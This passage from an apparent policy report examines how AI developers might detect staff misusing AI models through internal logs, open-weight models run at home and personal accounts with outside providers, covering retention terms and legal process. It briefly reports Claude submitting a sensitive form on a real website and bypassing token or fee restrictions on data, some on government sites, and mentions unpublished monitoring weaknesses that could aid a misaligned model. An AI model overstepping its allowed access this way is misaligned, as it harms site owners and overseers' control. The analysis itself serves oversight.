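The review also searched only for dangerous biology, so its results give little evidence about whether any contractor misused the models in other ways. The 62 transcripts were those one model had rated high risk, so any that it wrongly rated lower went unread, apart from the random sample of red-teaming.

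Still, if a model can read the human side of 133 million exchanges, cost is unlikely to be what stops a developer from reviewing its employees' prompts. Deciding which prompts are suspicious is much harder when the subject is less recognisable than harmful biology.

Anthropic also said that finding this failure made it more likely that similar, undiscovered ones existed.

### The contractors who obtained an API key

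The few contractors who reached Mythos Preview without permission used an API key, a credential that gives software direct access to a model. People on the feedback platforms had generally used the access Anthropic gave them while the safeguards were off, but these contractors went beyond theirs.

The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of an outside tip, but neither The Next Web nor the security blog mentions an earlier alarm from Anthropic's own systems.

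The company could have detected this kind of misuse from a usage log, without judging the content of any conversation. It knew which work it had assigned to each vendor, and the contractors were using models that were not part of that work. Comparing assignments with usage is simpler than guessing a person's intent from a prompt, but it requires an accurate, current list of who should be using which model.

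### What outsiders can verify

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from Anthropic. The company withheld the details of some monitoring weaknesses from the public version of its August report to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is defensible because the details could help a dishonest employee or a misaligned model, but it also means outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

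In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section of the August report using the internal version. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it cannot confirm that the logs contain what Anthropic believes they contain, because the reviewers relied solely on the company's document.

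Anthropic gave the widest access of any reviewer to an instance of Mythos 5, a Claude model, which searched the company's internal messages, documents and codebase for anything the draft report had misrepresented or left out. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful, but that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without addressing them in more detail.

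When an AI company's own model reviews the company's report on such models, the model's opinion is weak evidence that the report is complete. The model's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise, because the company had little reason to publish criticisms that it didn't think had merit.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the reports but had not done so for August. Access may improve, since Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who will see more internal information than outside reviewers usually do, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

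Anthropic has also begun to publish individual cases between its risk reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and said the effects had been minimal.

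These cases show that internal records can produce findings specific enough to publish. But the findings concern the model's conduct, not that of the staff who gave it the tasks. A company has reasons to keep disciplinary matters private, but it could still publish a yearly count of employees investigated for misusing a model. This would give outsiders their first indication of whether monitoring catches anyone.

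### What other developers disclose

OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic. It has promised to monitor all internal work with Astra-class models, which is, on its face, broader than the sampling described in Anthropic's August report. OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is an easy test, since employees probably notice the most obvious cases, and a monitor could flag all of those while missing every subtle one.

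Earlier in 2026, these were the only two developers known to have published anything about offline monitoring of their internal agents. Google DeepMind and xAI both answered the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, but the survey provides little information on this point. Of the five companies the institute asked about safeguards on internal use, only one reported keeping logs as part of its rules for helpful-only models.

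The other four may still keep logs. The question was about conditions for wide internal deployment, and a company might routinely log its internal tools without thinking of this as a safeguard. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can easily store the traffic. The survey does show that a developer can describe its rules for unrestricted models without saying whether it records their use.

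Companies have also said little about related policies. When the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic about its whistleblowing policy in the same survey, the company referred to its transparency website and said it expected to share more soon. Whistleblowing matters here because a colleague may notice misconduct that monitoring was not designed to detect.

The public record contains even less about xAI. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that the company has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Under that arrangement, it is unclear who would read any logs of what staff ask Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Next Web judged in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. Anthropic's problems are therefore better documented than its competitors' problems, but not necessarily worse.

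### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all deal with internal use. Delaney and colleagues designed their reporting guide for developers to use with all three. The rules address severe risks and leave developers considerable freedom in how to manage those risks.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company.

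Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

The law sets a high threshold for "catastrophic", covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee's use of an internal model to build a biological weapon would clearly be covered, but using it to copy a competitor's code or prepare to leave quietly with research notes usually would not.

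In its February report, Anthropic said that its risk reports might meet some regulatory requirements but that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. The public reports therefore may not reflect what California receives, which could include more detail about staff logging or none.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations over amendments, it closely follows the Californian law, but developers must report serious safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only if the developer has noticed the incident, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice the failure on its feedback platforms.

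The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess severe risks and report on them to the European Commission's AI Office. The code also includes measures aimed at insiders, such as background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights and controls on access to the devices that store them. These measures can show who accessed the weights, but they don't record what those people asked a model.

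None of the three expressly requires a developer to log or review its staff's prompts. Logging would make an assessment of internal risk easier to defend, and a regulator might ask how a company without logs could know that its staff were not misusing its models. For now, though, developers decide for themselves whether to keep logs. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators whether they log internal use, but the recommendation is not binding.

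## Open-weight models on private hardware

A developer's logs cover only the models it runs or gives its staff access to, so they don't cover an open-weight model on an employee's home computer. But the strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, and even they are months behind the best hosted models.

### After the download

To run a model locally, a person needs its weights and a program that loads them and answers prompts. The weights are files, usually available from a public hosting site. Once they are on the machine, the model can run without an internet connection. The company that trained the model does not receive the prompts and cannot cut off the user by closing an account.

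That company has nothing to hand over in response to a warrant either. Police could still get a warrant for the computer and read any chats the software had saved, but they would need some other reason to suspect its owner. The provider of a hosted service can be the first to suspect a user, as OpenAI was when its automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge account.

According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, monitoring, classifiers and user bans depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer cannot apply them to copies that other people run. Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken them. When the institute tested recent open-weight models on hacking, refusals barely interfered with the tests.

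Running a model privately is not suspicious in itself. People do it to keep their data to themselves, to adapt a model to a particular job, or to have a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including some of the institute's own, requires access to the weights. Many people at an AI developer will have professional reasons to try a competitor's open-weight model.

### How much memory a model needs

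A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Two bytes per parameter is common. Rounding the numbers more coarsely reduces this to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, has about 20 billion parameters. They take up 40 billion bytes, or 40 gigabytes (GB), at two bytes each, and 10 GB at half a byte each. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 140 times as many. The table gives the same calculation for these two models and two of intermediate size.

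| Model | Parameters | At two bytes each | At one byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These totals cover only the weights. The program also needs memory for the conversation, and a long document or coding session can add many gigabytes.

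Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion for each fragment of text it produces, so it answers faster than its size suggests. This doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next fragment may use different parameters.

### A laptop, a workstation and a rented server

The 20-billion-parameter model, stored at half a byte per parameter, barely fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The 120-billion-parameter model fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. A private buyer could put a similar chip in a workstation for roughly the price of a car.

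Ergo is too big for typical home hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total, and Kimi K3 would need three such servers. Newer chips have more memory, which would reduce the number needed, but few people have comparable hardware at home.

Someone who wants to use the largest models would therefore probably rent a server by the hour. This again involves a provider, which has a customer account and a billing record of when the server was running. The provider may not routinely see what happens on the server, but it can suspend the customer and hand over whatever it holds in response to a warrant. The customer's employer still has no ordinary way to get this information.

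Computing costs would stop few people. The AI Security Institute put the cost of one long hacking exercise at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These figures use the developers' prices for hosted access, where many customers share the machines. A private server would usually cost more per question because it sits idle between questions.

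### How far behind the best public models

On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a public closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of AI capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

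Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Earlier releases in Raschka's comparison started between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind.

The gap is wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, compares the two kinds of model on an index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, while the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171 (scores from Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the scores are based on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

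A model six months behind the frontier can still do harm. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

The leading open-weight models don't fit on ordinary hardware, so people who rely on it are further behind than any of these figures suggest. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. That finding is more than a year old, but it is a better guide than the three-month figure to what an employee can run on a gaming computer.

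### Why the measurements differ

Lags of three months and six to seven months can both be right, because they come from different tests. Part of the difference is probably due to the subject tested. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January, which is also shorter than the lag it later found for hacking. Closed models had meanwhile improved unusually fast at hacking. The AI Security Institute counted the April gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen. By October, GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with either model on Epoch AI's scores.

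Even within hacking, the size of the lag depends on the kind of task. When the AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 in the summer, the model was about four months behind on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. It was closer to seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had. The institute gives the second result less weight because the test used fewer networks than short tasks. The institute also could not tell whether models stalled because a step was too hard or because they could not keep a long plan going.

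CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached a similar overall view of GLM-5.2. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The measured lag also depends on whether a test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to public tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. If so, the private figure is the better guide to how open models would do on an unusual problem at work, which no developer could have prepared them for.

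Epoch AI got a similar impression when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

These comparisons all use publicly available closed models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap between open-weight and internal models wider. If a company's staff had a model six weeks before the public, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, an open-weight model that matches it three months after its public release is about four and a half months behind what staff had. An employee who switches to an open-weight model at home will usually get a worse assistant than the one at the office.

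### Converting months into task length

A lag in months gives little idea of how much less a model can do, but METR's time horizons offer a rough conversion. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

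The longest horizon that METR reports for a public model is 27 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind would have a horizon about 1.8 times shorter, or about 15 hours. At six and a half months behind, the middle of Epoch AI's range for hacking, the horizon would be about 3.5 times shorter, or just under eight hours. For someone using a home computer and a model a year behind, it would be about ten times shorter, or less than three hours.

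This calculation's main weakness is that it combines results from different tests. Raschka's lag comes from a general index and Barry's from hacking tests, while METR's doubling time comes largely from software tasks. An open-weight model might do better or worse on METR's tasks than its results on the other tests suggest.

The estimated gap in task length also depends on the doubling time used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag from METR's own data, which avoids mixing tests, and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and calculated that they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.3.

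The doubling time and the ratios calculated from it are more reliable than the horizons in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to finish each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the factor for a three-month lag between about 1.7 and 1.9. One kind of systematic error, however, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

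Even a reliable ratio does not measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular. This gives some reassurance about comparing models with horizons of many hours, but the data end in May 2026, and the pattern may not hold for the longer tasks that METR has since added.

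METR (2026) also cautions that a time horizon is not how long a model can work independently, and that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The measurements require the model to do the whole task without help. An insider who uses a model as an adviser can split a problem into parts, correct mistakes and try again, so the lag probably hinders a skilled person less than these factors suggest. On a simple problem, such as the failing copy job, it makes almost no difference.

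### A safeguard that stays in the weights

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a safeguard that doesn't require a provider. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Filtering training data has an advantage over refusals and classifiers because it keeps knowledge out of the model. If the model never learned a technique, it cannot simply repeat it to whoever downloads the weights. Weakening the model's refusals would not supply the missing knowledge, so that person would have to find it elsewhere.

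However, the effect was modest. The filtered model kept about nine-tenths of its original score, so the model Moonshot released to the public was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored only 33%. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general skill at programming and at understanding how systems fit together, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering might achieve more in subjects that depend on specialised facts, such as some areas of biology, but this result is not evidence for that.

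One company's filtering also does little unless other companies filter too, because anyone who wants help with hacking can download a different model. The filtering covers only one subject, so it doesn't stop a model from helping with an insider's everyday questions.

### What an employer can see

If an employee downloads a model over the office network, the company can see the connection and the amount of data transferred. At one gigabit per second, a 10 GB model takes less than a minute and a half to download, while the 1,400 GB version of Kimi K3 takes more than three hours. Even the larger download might not attract attention at an AI developer, where people move huge files every day and have good reasons to compare their own models with a competitor's. The company would not be able to tell from the network record what the employee meant to do with the model.

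An employer can see more on a company laptop. Device management software can list the programs and large files on it, and software allowlisting can block unapproved programs. But unless the program saves its chats or the company records the screen, the employer can see only that the employee has a model, not the prompts.

An employee could also run a large open-weight model on the company's own computing cluster, which has enough memory for it. The cluster's job scheduler would normally record who started the job, when, and how many chips it used. The company might not log the prompts, because the monitoring it set up for its own models may not cover other developers' models. Anthropic's August report described an employee's agent running on a cluster without a monitoring record, so this gap can occur even at a company that has put considerable effort into logging.

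When staff run a model on their own hardware at home, their employer can't see the download, the program or the prompts. It might see company material being transferred to that hardware. To get help with a developer's unreleased code or internal documents, staff have to give them to the model, and outbound traffic controls limit how much data can leave the company's network. But a general question about storage permissions or contract law requires no company files, so those controls would have nothing to detect.

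## Personal accounts with outside AI providers

An employee who wants a better model than they can run on a home computer can subscribe to one from an outside provider. The provider's safeguards still apply, and the provider keeps a record of the employee's use, which the employer can't see.

### Rivals, relatives and vetted programmes

The simplest case is an account with a competitor, such as an Anthropic engineer's ChatGPT subscription. Staff have good reasons to try competing products, and public safeguards rarely interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that it passed requests to an older model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The competitor also receives whatever the engineer's questions reveal about unreleased work, so these accounts concern an employer even if all its staff are honest.

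Some staff will have a personal account for their own employer's product. The employer then has a record of their chats, but it has that record as a consumer service provider, and its privacy terms affect how it can use the chats.

A relative's account is under the relative's name and payment details. The case of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device involves an account linked to the engineer's wife. However, providers may hold other data that could help identify the user. OpenAI also collects IP addresses, device identifiers and times of use, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). If the relative got the account through a job, administrators at the relative's employer may also be able to read the chats.

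Some security professionals and scientists can use less restricted models, such as OpenAI's Cyber models, after the outside provider vets them. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners. According to Forrester, Mythos 5 is available to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme.

Providers remove some safeguards for customers with vetted access, but they also know much more about those customers. Vetting is a weak defence against an insider because a security engineer at an AI developer does the work these programmes are meant to support. The provider can check the engineer's profession far more easily than their loyalty to their employer.

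A personal account is less private if it is opened with a work email address. OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, for example so that the employer can add it to a business account. Once it is added, the employer's administrators can read its content. Anthropic may link such an account to the employer's enterprise account, according to the July 2026 privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

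### How long the record lasts

The companies publish separate terms for consumers and businesses. The consumer terms in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The business terms come from OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's privacy guide for business customers (2026).

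| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Consumer chat that breaks the rules or that a person reviews | No fixed period for content behind a ban | Up to 2 years if flagged; classifier scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it |
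| Saved chat in a business account | Indefinitely by default; Enterprise owners can set a period | Until the customer deletes it | 3, 18 or 36 months in the Gemini app, as the administrator chooses |

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic normally remove it from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. All three companies keep some data longer when security or the law requires it. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

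Anthropic's longest retention period applies to the scores its classifiers give to flagged chats. Three years after a conversation, an investigator might learn that a classifier had flagged it but be unable to read it.

Retention is shorter for businesses that connect their own software to a model. Anthropic normally deletes their prompts and answers within 30 days, and doesn't store them for customers that have a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI offers the same option to qualifying organisations, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

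On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped honouring zero-retention agreements for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that classifiers can detect some misuse, such as espionage or a data extortion campaign, only by comparing many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats.

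Businesses that handle sensitive information objected, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that the company was backing away from the rule. The headline overstates the change, since *Covered Models*, published by Anthropic, still lists the 30-day minimum as the default for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications while Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The exemption doesn't cover the Mythos models, which are Anthropic's least restricted commercial models, so their use should leave a record for at least 30 days.

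In August, OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system is meant to detect patterns of misuse without keeping customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that it looks across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. If it works, OpenAI will be able to act against a customer whose prompts it never stored, but it will have much less to give an investigator afterwards.

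These exemptions are for organisations. Someone with an ordinary subscription can't negotiate zero retention, so a personal account will normally leave a record for at least a few days and often for years.

### Who can read the chats

OpenAI says its staff or contractors may open a consumer's chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models if the user has not opted out. It logs every access.

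Google has human reviewers read some consumer chats to improve its services and enforce its rules. Users can opt out of review for improvement by turning off a setting, but Google may still use human reviewers for safety. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so those reviewers would struggle to tell that a question came from a particular company's employee.

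Anthropic describes stricter rules for the business data it began retaining in June. By default, nobody at the company can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. The reviewers cannot alter the log of what they open.

Business customers get more control over who sees their staff's chats. Google does not have people review business content for model training without permission, and it gives administrators audit logs of how their staff use Gemini. Administrators of ChatGPT business accounts can read content directly. An employer that wants to see how its staff use outside models could buy them business accounts. Much of the honest use would probably move to these accounts because the employer pays, but staff could still keep personal ones.

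### What the providers detect

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a good guide to what a provider's investigators look for. It describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In each case, Anthropic disrupted the activity and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies.

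In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group used AI to run phishing campaigns, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its activity matched public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard.

In another case, a suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters breached a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. During other intrusions, suspected affiliates stole AI API keys. They used one key to attack further organisations, and even this blatant use continued for about three weeks.

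Anthropic found only one case involving a Fable or Mythos model, and it concerned distillation. The company credits its safeguards for the absence of hacking cases on these models. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three months when the period ended, and the count excludes any misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

Most enforcement happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. At 63,000 bans a day, people cannot have examined most of the accounts closely.

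The espionage group and the extortionists attacked outside organisations, built malicious tools and handled stolen data in bulk. An employee's everyday questions would give the same detection systems very little to find. Keeping the data for 30 days and comparing requests wouldn't help much, because honest customers also ask ordinary engineering questions month after month.

The provider may not know where the customer works. The provider and the employer also have no routine way to combine what they know, because a provider cannot send customers' questions to their employers.

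Detection is more likely when an employee pastes in recognisably confidential material, states a plan to steal it, or asks for help with a subject that the classifiers cover. Someone at an AI developer who collects answers from a rival's model in bulk, even for a legitimate comparison, may also appear to the rival to be distilling it. However, the rival would be protecting its own model and would have no particular interest in whether the person was also betraying their employer.

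### What a provider may volunteer

Providers' privacy terms let them disclose more data voluntarily than readers might expect from their policies on government requests. OpenAI may share personal data, including information about a person's interactions, with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties. Its grounds include preventing illegal activity, protecting the public, and determining at its sole discretion that someone has violated its terms or the law. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has the same clause.

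Anthropic broadened its wording in July 2026, but only for consumer accounts, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). ConductAtlas's comparison shows that the company may now disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to protect the rights, property or security of Anthropic, its users "or others". That last phrase seems to cover a competitor whose model weights an insider is about to steal.

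US law allows less disclosure than these terms do. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits a company that offers a communications service to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' stored messages. It makes exceptions for the customer's consent, for certain emergencies, for some evidence of crime that the company finds by accident, and for protecting the company's own rights or property. It has no exception for protecting another company's property.

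If the Act applies to AI chats, a provider that suspected a rival's employee would take less legal risk by going to the police in an emergency than by sending the chats to the rival. The provider might argue that the customer consented to disclosure by accepting its privacy policy, but a court might find that consent too general. The Act allows providers to give other account records to private parties, so the provider could more easily confirm that an account existed and when someone used it.

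It is uncertain whether the Act applies, because Congress wrote it with email and data processing in mind, and a person talking to a chatbot is not messaging another person. The major providers nonetheless follow similar rules when the government asks for data.

### Getting records by legal process

A police investigator who knows which account to look for can first ask the provider to preserve its data. After a valid US request, OpenAI keeps the data for up to 90 days and will extend this by another 90, which gives the investigator time to get court approval before routine deletion. A subpoena is enough for details such as the account holder's name, but OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent for the chats.

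The request must identify the account unambiguously and specify the period it covers. OpenAI tells the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. Anthropic also requires valid legal process outside emergencies, generally notifies users, and may reject a request that is too broad or vague. OpenAI's Irish company handles requests about European users under Irish law, and foreign police have to go through diplomatic or other government channels.

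Investigators don't always need a name to request a user's data. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The administrator of child abuse websites told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and answers. The government used this text to ask OpenAI who had entered the prompts, and OpenAI returned a spreadsheet of data. The same method could identify an account in a relative's name if investigators already had some distinctive text from it.

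Government requests for user data are becoming more common. Pfefferkorn cites 71 requests to OpenAI in the second half of 2024. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account information, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, about eleven times as many in total. These totals exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI has to report separately and in ranges. Even so, 146 content requests in six months is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Police are unlikely to ask for an employee's chats unless they already suspect a crime.

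An employer cannot get a warrant, but it can sue and then subpoena the provider. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas from the state court in Santa Clara or the federal court for Northern California, and from other states' courts once a California court has adopted them (OpenAI, 2026). It notifies the user where possible. It may object if the employer has not first sought the chats from the employee in the lawsuit, and it warns that a name, phone number or IP address alone may not be enough to find an account.

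The Stored Communications Act is another obstacle, because courts have generally held that it bars providers from releasing message contents in response to a civil subpoena. Asking the court to make the employee produce the chats is usually more realistic, since the employee can export them from the account and could be penalized for deleting them after a lawsuit begins. But the employer needs enough evidence to sue before it can see any of the chats, so this process mostly helps to prove suspicions the employer already has.

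### Company devices and private ones

On a company laptop, an employer can block AI websites, list the ones people visit, or record the screen. For example, a staff privacy notice from OpenAI (2023) lists login, download and print records, keystrokes and whatever security software picks up as data the company may collect, to the extent that local law permits. OpenAI said it did not generally look at monitoring data routinely but could do so when investigating a possible breach of policy. The notice dates from October 2023, and OpenAI may have changed its practice since then.

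Keystroke logging on a work laptop could capture a question typed into a personal account. US federal law gives employers considerable freedom to collect these records. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting messages as people send them, but generally allows it if one party consents, and employers often obtain consent through their device policies. Some states have stricter rules.

Owning a work laptop does not authorise an employer to log in to someone's private account. The Stored Communications Act makes it an offence to obtain stored messages by deliberately accessing a communications service without authorisation. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a federal court in New York found that an employer had violated the Act by reading a former employee's personal email, using login details still saved on a company computer.

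When staff use personal AI accounts on their own phone or laptop over a home connection, the employer doesn't see any of that use. The employer may be able to manage work software installed on a private device, but this doesn't entitle it to read everything else on the device.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also bars employers from requiring or asking employees to disclose a password for their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence, or divulge its contents. The law, section 980 of the state's Labor Code, defines social media to include "online services or accounts", which on a plain reading covers a private chatbot account.

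The section makes an exception for investigations, under which an employer keeps any existing right to ask an employee to divulge personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to alleged misconduct or lawbreaking. The employer may use that content only for the investigation or a related proceeding. The exception doesn't mention passwords, but employers can still demand the password to a device they issued. A developer with a specific suspicion could ask an engineer for relevant chats, but it could not require all its engineers to submit their chat histories every month. The section also gives an employer no power over an employee's spouse.

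UK and EU rules on monitoring workers are based on data protection law and apply to company devices as well. In its 2023 guidance, the UK Information Commissioner's Office expects employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring, tell workers what they collect and why, and choose the least intrusive method that achieves the purpose. Employers must assess the impact first if monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights. The Office allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected criminal activity, and notes that people expect more privacy at home.

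In 2017, national data protection authorities in the EU issued a joint opinion on data processing at work. They preferred preventing misuse to detecting it, for example by blocking certain sites instead of recording everything staff do online. They also doubted that employees can freely consent to monitoring, given the employer's power over them, and warned that software on an employee's own device could capture details of private and family life.

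The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach the same year in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, about a man who lost his job after his employer read his messages. He had set up the account for work at the employer's request, and had broken company rules by using it for private conversations. The court still found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go.

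An AI developer in London or Dublin could lawfully block outside chatbots on company laptops, or log connections to them, if it told staff and could justify the measure. Routinely reading the prompts would be harder to justify, especially when blocking would protect the company's files just as well. None of these rules gives the developer a general way to see what staff ask on their own devices.

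### When the employer is also the provider

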